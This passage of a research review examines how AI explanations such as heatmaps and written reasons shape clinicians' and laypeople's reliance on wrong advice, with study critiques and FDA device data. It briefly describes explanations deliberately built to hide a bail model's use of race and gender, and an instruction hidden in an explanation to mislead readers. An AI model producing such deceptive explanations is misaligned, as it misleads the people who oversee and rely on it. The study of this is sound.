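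The wrong advice caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy. Adding heatmaps to it raised accuracy by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat, had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy. Most of the lost accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases that the patients did not have. Overreliance would produce this pattern, because all three biases made the AI report a disease too often.

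These heatmaps showed, more or less faithfully, that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. They were neither hallucinated nor especially persuasive, and the researchers had expected clinicians to notice the problem and ignore the prediction. In an interview in The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the maps were meant to be obvious and called the result surprising.

One possible reason is that clinicians have to draw their own conclusion from a heatmap. To benefit from the map of the bones, a clinician has to know that the colours mark what influenced the score, notice that the lungs are unmarked, and decide that this is enough reason to discard the score. A clinician who expects heatmaps to be vague might stop before the last step. Jabbour and colleagues list as a limitation that their participants were the people who make treatment decisions, and that other clinicians might understand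 the explanations better.

These heatmaps were "revealing" in the scheme from the previous experiment, and Kayser and colleagues found that revealing heatmaps help people detect mistakes. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a benefit of 4 or 5 points, similar to the effects Kayser and colleagues found, would easily fit within Jabbour and colleagues' confidence interval. But it would still leave clinicians well below their accuracy without AI.

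### Persuasive reasons without invented signs

Written reasons did more harm than heatmaps in a larger experiment on skin disease. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The published results for laypeople with written reasons include a gain of about 13% when the AI was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. Both match the more detailed figures in the preprint.

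The laypeople looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's answer with only a confidence level, with a heatmap, with similar photographs that had the same label, or with a written reason. They also varied whether participants saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own.

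Accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows how this change, in percentage points, depended on what people saw and whether the AI was right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reason | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

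Laypeople lost 14.6 points when they received wrong advice without any explanation. Heatmaps increased the loss by only 0.7 points, while written reasons increased it by 6.5. After adjustment for differences between participants, the estimated extra loss from written reasons was 4.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). The effect is probably real but could be quite small.

As in the invented example of doctors reading 100 cases, average accuracy hid the extra overreliance. Written reasons did best overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If people responded the same way to other AIs, showing written reasons would still work better than showing the AI's answer alone, as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

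GPT-4V, a vision-language model made by OpenAI, wrote the reasons. Its mistakes were in interpretation, as it often cited textbook criteria that the mole met only partly or unclearly. It rarely mentioned signs that were absent from the photograph. In one case, the classifier mistook an atypical but benign mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V cited the mole's symmetry, border and colour, and wrote that one half did not match the other. Someone checking that claim against the photograph could well have agreed, since atypical moles can be uneven too.

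So an explanation can mislead people even when it doesn't invent any feature of the patient. The reasons could still be unsupported in the other sense, because nothing ensured that they described how the classifier had reached its answer. A separate model, GPT-4V, was given that answer and wrote reasons to support it.

Poor written reasons worked nearly as well as good ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness, with only moderate agreement. When the AI was right, written reasons had the most noticeable advantage over heatmaps among explanations the dermatologists had rated as low quality. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article about the published study, Zewe reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, written reasons also made people's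 confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent account saves people the work of interpreting a heatmap or comparing photographs, and that a phrase such as "irregular border" can change what people see in an ambiguous image. They also admit that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. A more tentative prompt might have produced less persuasive reasons, so the 6.5-point figure applies to these texts, not to written explanations in general.

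### Primary care physicians and a low starting point

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses, with an autocomplete list of 445 diseases. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. With an AI that was right in about 79% of cases, that figure rose by 21.5 percentage points.

Physicians gained most from the bare answer (25.8 points) and least from written reasons (17.7 points). Zewe reports the same order for the published version. However, the p-value for this difference in the preprint is 0.268, so the difference is weak evidence that written reasons hindered physicians. With written reasons, physicians' confidence did track their accuracy better than it did without AI, even when the AI was wrong.

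When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any type of explanation. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of resilience and describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". A simpler explanation for at least part of this result is that the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Each saw about 2.5 cases with a wrong AI answer. If they would have got 11.5% of those right unaided, each would have had about 0.3 correct answers to lose. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would also have shown no change in accuracy.

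The researchers tried to separate expertise from difficulty by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. They classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right, and a larger share of students than physicians met this definition.

This comparison is better than one between physicians and laypeople, but the measure has the same weakness. It also counts people as deferential if they ignore the AI and get the difficult cases wrong on their own. At 11.5% accuracy, about three quarters of physicians would miss every case with a wrong AI answer even if the AI had no influence on them. Among laypeople, who were right about 70% of the time, only around 9% would miss both.

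The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. Deferential laypeople started at 65.8% accuracy and the others at 72.5%. Weaker readers may well rely on the AI more, but the definition would tend to put them in the deferential group even if they didn't.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Participants in the experiment made two decisions per photograph. In half of the conditions, they saw the AI's answer before making their first decision, then decided again with the AI's advice hidden. In the other half, they first decided alone, then decided again after seeing the advice.

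The order made no clear difference to final accuracy. The gap was half a percentage point for laypeople and 2 points for physicians, though the confidence interval for physicians (−9.1 to 5.0) is wide enough to include a fairly large effect in either direction.

The share of deferential participants tended to rise when the AI went first. Among laypeople it was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, for those who saw written reasons. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice.

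That figure comes from a small number of physicians. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of explanation and order, so each combination had about 19 people, and 19 points is three or four of them. The finding makes sense, since a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis has something to compare with the AI's reasons, but a larger study is needed to show how much the order matters for physicians.

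### Heatmaps added to mostly good advice

Other experiments tested whether adding an explanation to the AI's answer helps in general, without focusing on cases where the AI is wrong. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs on their own, then with an AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the heatmap added.

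The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the improvement. The heatmap accounted for 0.8 points, or about seven extra correct answers over 875 readings, which was not statistically significant. Because the steps always came in the same order, even those seven might have come from another look at the scan. The averages also don't show whether the heatmaps helped with right predictions and hurt with wrong ones, as in the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues. Kayser and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which heatmaps did not improve the detection of lung nodules, and another in which visual explanations helped doctors who were not specialists in the task.

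Specialists have benefited from an AI's explanations in at least one study. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists achieved a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when it also explained them (p = 0.013). Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. The same people took part in both phases, so practice may account for some of the difference.

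This type of system gives explanations in terms that dermatologists use. An earlier paper, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that its explanations agreed closely with dermatologists' own and raised their confidence and trust compared with an ordinary AI. The familiar terms make the explanations easier to check and possibly more useful than a heatmap. They are not necessarily safer when the AI is wrong, since experts had rated the misleading explanations in the X-ray experiment as more correct.

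### Accepting the reasons but not the diagnosis

Most of these studies infer what clinicians thought of an explanation from their diagnoses. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022) let radiologists change the AI's explanations as well as judge its predictions, so it could look at the two responses separately. The model was right on about 75% of the study's images.

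When the AI's predictions were wrong, the radiologists' versions of the explanations did not differ significantly from the AI's for any finding except lung opacity. The paper concludes that the radiologists relied too much on the explanations. But they were less willing to accept the predictions themselves, and the explanations had no visible effect on how well their trust matched the AI's performance.

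The conclusion about overreliance is stronger than the evidence supports. A non-significant difference may only mean that the study was too small to detect one. The radiologists may also have been right to accept the explanations, because an explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still accompany a wrong diagnosis. In that case, a careful radiologist would agree with the description and reject the diagnosis. The result does show that agreement with an explanation is a poor measure of whether someone followed the advice.

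### Expertise, task and room for error

Wrong advice can mislead clinicians as well as laypeople, though the skin study alone might suggest that doctors resist it. In the respiratory failure study, wrong advice lowered the performance of practising hospital clinicians by 11.3 points, not much less than the 14.6-point drop among laypeople judging moles.

Much of the difference between the two groups of clinicians could come from their starting accuracy. Suppose both adopt the AI's wrong answer in 30% of cases, regardless of what they would have said on their own. Clinicians who would have been right 73% of the time lose about 22 percentage points of accuracy, while physicians who would have been right 11.5% of the time lose about 3.5. The second group would look far more resistant in an experiment that measures accuracy, even though both are equally easy to mislead.

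The number of possible answers also affects how well accuracy measures resistance to the AI's errors. When the only choices are melanoma and a harmless mole, anyone who rejects a wrong answer is automatically right. A physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis from a list of 445 still has to find the correct one, so a successful rejection often doesn't show up in the accuracy score. To compare the groups fairly, researchers would need to count how often each person switched to the AI's wrong answer.

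Expertise probably helps, but mainly when the reader can check the explanation. A dermatologist can look at a mole and judge whether its border is irregular enough to be worrying, while a layperson has to rely on the AI for what counts as irregular. The hospital clinicians knew that pneumonia affects the lungs, not the bones, but they may not have known how to read a heatmap, which medical training doesn't necessarily teach.

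The most direct way to isolate the effect of an explanation is to change only the explanation and keep the patient and the advice the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this with an AI that recommends insulin doses and lists how much each piece of patient information contributed. For 10 cases, the researchers shuffled the list to match contributions with the wrong items, and experts removed any combination that might have made sense by accident. Doctors first chose a dose alone, then after seeing the AI's dose, and then after also seeing the shuffled list, which they didn't know was false.

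The doctors had seen the AI's recommendation before the last step, so it can't be the cause of any change at that step. A change could still come from having another chance to think, so the researchers' comparison with genuine explanations is necessary. They combined the accuracy of the dose and the doctor's confidence into a single score. Reporting the two separately would be more informative, because a false explanation does some harm if it makes the doctor more confident in a dose, even without changing the dose.

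## Experiments and a court ruling outside medicine

Experiments on wrong explanations are easier to run outside medicine because participants are easier to recruit and mistakes harm nobody. But many participants are novices, and the tasks are often simpler than reading a scan.

### Experts and novices identifying birds

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues asked 136 people to name the species of birds in photographs. A short test divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 novices, who averaged 39%. Each person identified 12 birds alone, then answered again after seeing an AI's answer and an explanation. For some people the explanation was a one-sentence description of the bird, and for others it was the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data.

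The AI was right about six of the 12 birds. Half of the explanations were correct, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, so a correct explanation of a wrong answer supported the mistake. This differs from explanation correctness or faithfulness because it compares the explanation only with the AI's answer. A correct set of photographs showed three birds of the named species, while an incorrect set included at least two of other species.

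The table gives average results for people who saw photographs.

| Who saw them, and whether the photographs matched the AI's answer | Wrong at first, switched to the AI's right answer | Right at first, kept that answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, matching | 56% | 29% |
| Experts, not matching | 40% | 57% |
| Novices, matching | 91% | 4% |
| Novices, not matching | 65% | 6% |

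When the AI was wrong, experts kept a right answer about half as often if the photographs matched the AI's answer. Kayser and colleagues found the same pattern with doctors. Photographs that did not match the AI's answer seemed to make experts less willing to accept it when it was right, although the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.10).

The 4% and 6% for novices are based on few cases, because novices had few right answers to abandon. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports a further analysis of the experiment, with accuracy figures for each group. These imply that the 25 novices who saw photographs got only about 25 of their 300 first answers right. As with the primary care physicians in the skin study, low starting accuracy makes it hard to measure how easily people are misled.

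The novices' final accuracy is more informative. It was 49.3% with matching photographs and 36.7% with photographs that did not match. The gap was smaller with written descriptions, where accuracy was 48.8% when they matched and 42.9% when they did not.

Morrison and colleagues concluded that photographs were more deceptive than text. However, three photographs of different species visibly contradict the AI's answer, while many descriptions were vague enough to fit several species. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the two types of explanation give people different information, so the experiment can't show that pictures are more deceptive in general. The tone of the text made no measurable difference to how much people relied on the AI, whether it wrote "definitely" or "might be".

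### Explanations that conceal what a model uses

Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested a more deliberate deception in *"How Do I Fool You?"* (2020). They built a model that based bail decisions partly on defendants' race and gender, which people familiar with bail considered unacceptable. They then wrote explanations that reproduced most of the model's decisions but used features correlated with race and gender instead. People who saw these explanations were much more willing to trust the model than people who saw explanations that revealed its use of race and gender.

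An explanation can therefore predict a model's answers well and still be unfaithful. For example, if a classifier relied on the chest tube, an explanation that mentioned only the trapped air would be unfaithful. Lakkaraju and Bastani measured trust in the model but did not test whether people made worse bail decisions.

### Do misleading pictures persuade more than misleading text?

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on tutoring, states that "visually misleading cues often carry greater persuasive power than textual errors". It cites *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making* (Morrison, Shin and colleagues, 2023) for this, but that experiment doesn't support such a general claim.

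Its 60 online participants compared satellite images from before and after natural disasters, judged how badly a building was damaged and marked its location with a pin. They then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI but was written by other people. The advice always began with a damage rating, followed by marks on the image, notes about the marks and an overall explanation. Participants could revise their answers after each step.

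The best evidence for the claim comes from cases where the damage rating was right but the marks were misplaced. With one style of explanation, which argued from cause and effect, many participants moved their pins to the wrong place as soon as the marks appeared. But a mark on an image directly shows where to put a pin, and the text had not yet appeared. The researchers also did not randomly assign participants to see either a visual error or an equivalent written one.

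The styles of explanation were also paired with different images. For misplaced marks, the cause-and-effect style appeared with an image of a hurricane, and another style with an image of an earthquake. Each combination had only 15 participants, so one person changed a result by almost 7 percentage points. The clearest effect of text was that notes in the cause-and-effect style helped participants reject a wrong damage rating.

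Chen and colleagues' own experiment gives more reason to worry about text. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, supplied the advice, and the researchers chose examples so that the advice was right 80% of the time. Each person judged 20 examples in each of five conditions. The table shows errors averaged across both groups.

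| What people saw | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52.6% | 23.7% |
| AI's answer only | 70.8% | 17.0% |
| Answer and highlighted words | 72.4% | 15.0% |
| Answer and written reason | 77.4% | 13.5% |
| Answer, highlights and reason | 77.9% | 12.1% |

The no-AI row is important because people made many of the same mistakes without the AI. When the AI was wrong, seeing its answer alone raised people's error rate by about 18 percentage points, and adding a written reason raised it by almost 7 more. Written reasons also helped people accept right answers, so they barely changed overall accuracy. Highlights had no clear effect on either kind of error. They marked words in a sentence rather than areas of an image, so this experiment can't settle whether pictures or text are more persuasive.

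The tutors followed the AI less often, which Chen and colleagues describe as experts relying on it too little. But without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the online participants 71.4%. The tutors had more training but were no better at this task, so the result is weak evidence about people whose expertise does make them more accurate.

In their paper on satellite images, Morrison and colleagues summarize two earlier experiments that tested faulty heatmaps more directly. Chu and colleagues asked people to estimate ages from photographs and showed them heatmaps that marked meaningful, irrelevant or random areas. The heatmaps did not improve accuracy or trust. Nourani and colleagues found that meaningless heatmaps made people think a system was less accurate. People can evidently notice a bad heatmap, but these results don't show that they would notice a plausible one that was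 unfaithful.

### Persuasive writing and unread explanations

If written reasons make people agree with an AI, more persuasive writing might make the problem worse. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Participants used a table of facts about a person to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They all saw a prediction from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and some also saw an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

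The researchers expected persuasive explanations to reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not differ clearly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance suggested that the more persuasive versions also made people slower and worse at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones.

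Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, which may have limited the harm by showing them how often the AI failed. Doctors seldom get such quick feedback. The extremely persuasive explanations also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put some readers off.

An explanation can only persuade people who read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants answered first without the AI, then saw its suggestion and answered again. Depending on their group, they saw either no explanation or the factors behind the suggestion, shown as highlights in a table, a bar chart or a text.

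In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those shown the explanation, 87% missed or ignored the instruction. The test was somewhat unfair because the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer on that question, which gave them little reason to read on. But across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases.

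Compared with no explanation, people took about 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times with a bar chart and 4 times with text. Experience with AI made almost no difference to this time (an estimated increase of 2%, with a confidence interval from −20% to +30%). The comparison between formats is less reliable because highlights were tested in the first round, with suggestions scripted by the researchers, while charts and text were tested in the second, with a real model.

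People were right 75.1% of the time when they took less than two seconds over their final answer and 66.8% of the time when they took more than 20, probably because they spent longer on difficult cases. Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) ran another experiment, on matching images, for *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*. People who knew more about AI did better but engaged less with the explanations, which they used mainly to check their answers.

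### Which findings should apply to clinicians

The result for expert birdwatchers is the most likely to apply elsewhere. They knew the subject and had already given the right answer, yet they often abandoned it when the explanation fitted the AI's mistake. Doctors reading X-rays responded similarly. Written reasons should also increase agreement with both right and wrong advice elsewhere, since they have done so in several tasks and among both doctors and laypeople. The size of the effect will depend on the task and on how often the AI is wrong.

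The novices' near-total deference to the AI probably won't extend to specialists, although it could apply to a doctor working far outside their field. The laypeople in the skin study by Xu and colleagues resemble patients more than dermatologists. The very short reading times are also hard to generalize to doctors. Online participants chose between two answers with little at stake, while a doctor is responsible for a patient but may have dozens of scans waiting.

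### AI-enhanced video in State v. Puloka

A murder case in Washington State also raised the issue of generated detail, in video evidence. Joshua Puloka, accused of killing three people in a shooting outside a bar near Seattle in 2021, claimed self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a phone video of the shooting that they had enhanced with AI software from Topaz Labs. In March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough refused to admit the enhanced version.

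The original video was blurred and low-resolution. The software increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold, filling in the new ones with its own predictions. The defence argued that this only made the same events easier to see. A forensic video analyst for the prosecution testified that the software had added new detail and removed some of the original detail. The defence's video expert, whose background was in creative production, did not know what data the software's models were trained on.

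Washington courts admit evidence based on a new scientific method only if experts in the field generally accept the method. McCullough found that forensic video analysts had not accepted this one. He wrote that the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He also worried that the video would confuse the jury, muddle eyewitness testimony and lead to a long dispute about how the software worked.

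The enhanced video in this case resembles a counterfactual image only in that a generator may have added something the camera did not record. No classifier had given an answer, so the video had no model output to explain.

The ruling kept the enhanced video from jurors, so it doesn't show how they would respond to one. It records one trial judge's view of the risk, and other courts don't have to follow it. To measure the effect, researchers could randomly assign mock jurors or investigators to see either an original video or an enhanced one with a known false detail, such as an object in someone's hand, and then ask them what happened. A third group should see the original enlarged without AI, since enlargement alone might change people's answers.

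## Observations in hospitals and reviews of the whole literature

In the experiments described so far, no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Researchers have seldom observed how doctors use explanations while treating patients, and the best-known example is easy to misread.

### Heatmaps in two emergency departments

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, reports that 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses. The original paper on that study does not support this account.

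*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) described a tool that UC San Diego Health introduced in two emergency departments in March 2020. Over about a month, the departments had 5,125 visits, and the tool produced heatmaps for 1,855 chest X-rays. Research assistants contacted physicians remotely during their shifts and asked them three short questions about individual X-rays. They collected 202 responses from 24 attending (senior) physicians and 21 residents.

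The researchers asked physicians whether the heatmap had contributed to their decisions, and physicians answered yes in 41 responses (20%). They reported an influence on the treatment plan in 12 of these, on tests in 11 and on the final diagnosis in six (about 3% of all responses). Several also said that the AI had led them to order COVID-19 tests that came back positive. The researchers did not compare diagnoses made with and without the heatmap, or check any diagnosis against a reference.

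The heatmap showed the model's estimated probability of pneumonia at each pixel, and it wasn't made with Grad-CAM either. Because the heatmap was the AI's prediction itself, not an explanation of a separate score, the study can't show what an explanation adds to a prediction.

Physicians could decline to respond, so the sample may contain too many enthusiasts or critics. People also don't always notice what has influenced them. In earlier tests, the model had wrongly flagged about 27 of every 100 X-rays without pneumonia. Carlile and colleagues did not report which of the 202 heatmaps were wrong or how physicians responded to those. They presented the survey as a source of hypotheses for a randomized trial.

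### What an unchanged diagnosis can hide

The heatmaps could still have done harm even if no physician had changed a diagnosis. Suppose a doctor overlooks a faint pneumonia and the heatmap shows nothing there either. The diagnosis stays the same, so a comparison of diagnoses before and after the heatmap would show no effect. But without the false reassurance, the doctor might have looked again or called a radiologist.

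A misleading heatmap can also do harm without affecting the diagnosis, for example by leading a physician to order an unnecessary scan or send a patient home too early. In San Diego, physicians mentioned tests and treatment about twice as often as the final diagnosis.

Detecting rare harms also requires large samples. If none of 202 heatmaps had led to a wrong diagnosis, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, heatmaps would lead to wrong diagnoses for about 28 patients over 1,855 X-rays. This calculation assumes a random sample, which the survey did not have.

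### Fifty-one studies, most of them small

The systematic review covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had 10 clinicians. The largest, the *GANterfactual* experiment, had 118 participants, but only eight of them had experience in healthcare, so the review's total of 861 clinicians is about 110 too high.

The reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and eight as low, which adds up to 52, one more than the number of studies. They automatically rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary". The San Diego survey and *GANterfactual* were both rated as low risk, but neither answers the question at hand.

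The table shows the direction of the results in studies that, in the reviewers' judgement, measured each outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

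The row on decisions makes explanations look more helpful than they are. It counts the study of neurosurgeons reading brain scans as a positive result, but nearly all of the improvement in that study came from the AI's prediction, not the heatmap. The same row lists the San Diego survey as finding no effect, although the survey never measured accuracy. The counts also give a study of six clinicians the same weight as one of 97.

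Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Both positive results came from designs meant to make clinicians think harder. One design gave arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. In the mixed study, explanations raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. In the study that found no effect, coloured maps did not improve orthopaedists' accuracy. One of the negative studies found that more detailed explanations lowered clinicians' accuracy in diagnosing breast cancer.

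These studies sampled six to 28 clinicians and used very different explanations, so they can't show how often explanations cause overreliance. Little of the favourable evidence on trust comes with a test of what happens when the AI is wrong.

### Where the 86% figure comes from

The other negative result is a figure in the systematic review, which reports that clinicians complied with the AI 86% of the time "even on deliberately misclassified cases". It comes from *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), a study of 10 clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. The AI predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be admitted or could be treated at home.

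The clinicians saw no heatmaps or altered images. The AI used a table of facts such as age, blood tests and other illnesses, along with numerical scores that software had extracted from a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians saw three explanations:

- SHAP, a ranked list of how much each fact had pushed the prediction towards admission or home
- a small decision tree
- a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the facts and the outcome depend on each other

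Each clinician judged 10 cases, five that the AI had classified correctly, then five it had misclassified. The 86% agreement rate covers all 100 judgements, including the 50 about correct predictions. If the clinicians accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. If they rejected any correct predictions, they accepted more of the wrong ones, possibly all 50.

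Even 72% is high, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused overreliance. Every case came with explanations, and the clinicians gave no decision of their own before seeing the AI's, so some would probably have made the same choice unaided. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what had happened to the patient during the pandemic. Two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked seemed to find the misclassified cases much harder, which suggests that many were borderline. Agreeing with the AI about a borderline patient is less worrying than agreeing with an obvious mistake. Bergomi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future studies record decisions before and after each explanation.

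### What clinicians prefer and how well they do

The clinicians in Pavia preferred SHAP to the other two explanations. It was also the quickest to read. The two clinicians who thought aloud took an average of 17 seconds to read it, compared with more than 30 for the decision tree. But the clinicians saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed with the AI, so the study can't show whether SHAP led to better decisions. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that SHAP's simplicity could encourage overreliance, while the effort of reading a tree might reduce it.

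The clinicians' general attitudes to AI predicted their behaviour no better. Two of the 10 had expressed scepticism about AI beforehand, but both agreed with it 90% of the time.

A larger study compared opinions with performance more directly. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic syndromes from photographs of children's faces. The researchers deliberately included photographs that the AI misclassified. The geneticists first answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned 18 geneticists to see only the prediction and 13 to also see a heatmap and scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth.

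The table shows how answers changed after the geneticists saw the AI's output. Accuracy is in percentage points, and confidence is on a five-point scale.

| Measure and what geneticists saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, prediction only | +19.0 | −21.3 |
| Accuracy, prediction and explanation | +14.6 | −20.5 |
| Confidence, prediction only | +0.30 | −0.06 |
| Confidence, prediction and explanation | +0.41 | −0.15 |

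With explanations, confidence rose more when the AI was right and fell more when it was wrong, as it should. But wrong predictions still led both groups to get about a fifth of their answers wrong. The geneticists were misled even though they were sceptical of the heatmaps. The systematic review, however, says they reported "high satisfaction" with the explanations.

A satisfaction survey cannot detect overreliance, because measuring it requires knowing which answers were wrong and what the person did with each one. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. One doctor accepts all 80 right answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, while another accepts 65 right answers and all 20 wrong ones. Both accept 85 answers and might give the AI the same rating, even though the second doctor accepts four times as many wrong answers.

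The more dangerous system could even score higher on the survey. Doctors often don't find out that a diagnosis was wrong until much later, if at all, so a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer feels as helpful as a good explanation of a right one. Doctors can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. The systematic review describes a study of 27 ophthalmologists, who often thought they understood the AI's outputs better than they did.

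Researchers rely heavily on self-reports to measure trust. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of those 57, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour and only six checked whether trust matched the AI's performance (some used more than one method). The reviewers warn against treating higher reported trust as evidence of appropriate reliance.

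Research on cancer imaging has a similar gap. Fotopoulos (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, found that only 193 of 371 studies had validated their explanations. Of those, 104 relied on the opinions of experts or users and 10 on quantitative measures.

### What authorized products display

How much this research applies to hospitals depends on what their software shows. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) examined 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that the FDA had cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Giving no explanation was more common than giving any one type of explanation, largely because 59% of the products were for triage. Triage products flag urgent scans for a doctor to read sooner and do not mark the suspicious area.

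Most products that offered an explanation showed a location, such as a box or a heatmap. Five described the finding in words, five gave measurements and one showed similar past cases. None used counterfactual images.

McNamara and colleagues counted any marked location as an explanation, including the output of products designed mainly to find lesions. Such a mark, like the San Diego heatmap, may be the AI's answer rather than an account of how the AI reached that answer. If so, a box around healthy tissue is a wrong answer, and the computer tests of faithfulness described earlier don't directly apply.

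The survey is also more than three years old, and newer products may include counterfactual images or written reasons. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reports that the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices of all kinds by December 2025. Lunde linked only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. If misleading explanations were harming patients, studies of these products would be unlikely to reveal it.

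### Why incident reports are silent

General literature searches find no report of a patient harmed by a misleading visual explanation, but they don't cover the individual records in regulators' databases, which are hard to search. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* found that databases in several countries lack codes specific to AI and that reports vary in detail. In the United States, manufacturers must report adverse events, but doctors and patients don't have to.

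Many reports are also incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* analysed 943 reports about AI devices in the FDA's public database and calls the amount of missing information a significant concern. A 2024 plan for a systematic review, *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, cites concerns that many adverse events never become known.

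Harm from an explanation would be especially easy to miss. If a doctor saw a convincing heatmap over healthy lung and diagnosed pneumonia, the hospital would probably record a misdiagnosis by the doctor. Tracing the error to the heatmap would require a saved copy, evidence that the doctor had looked at it, and reason to think the doctor would otherwise have decided differently. The lack of known reports is therefore weak evidence of how often such harm occurs.

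## Trials of warnings, labels and changes to the interface

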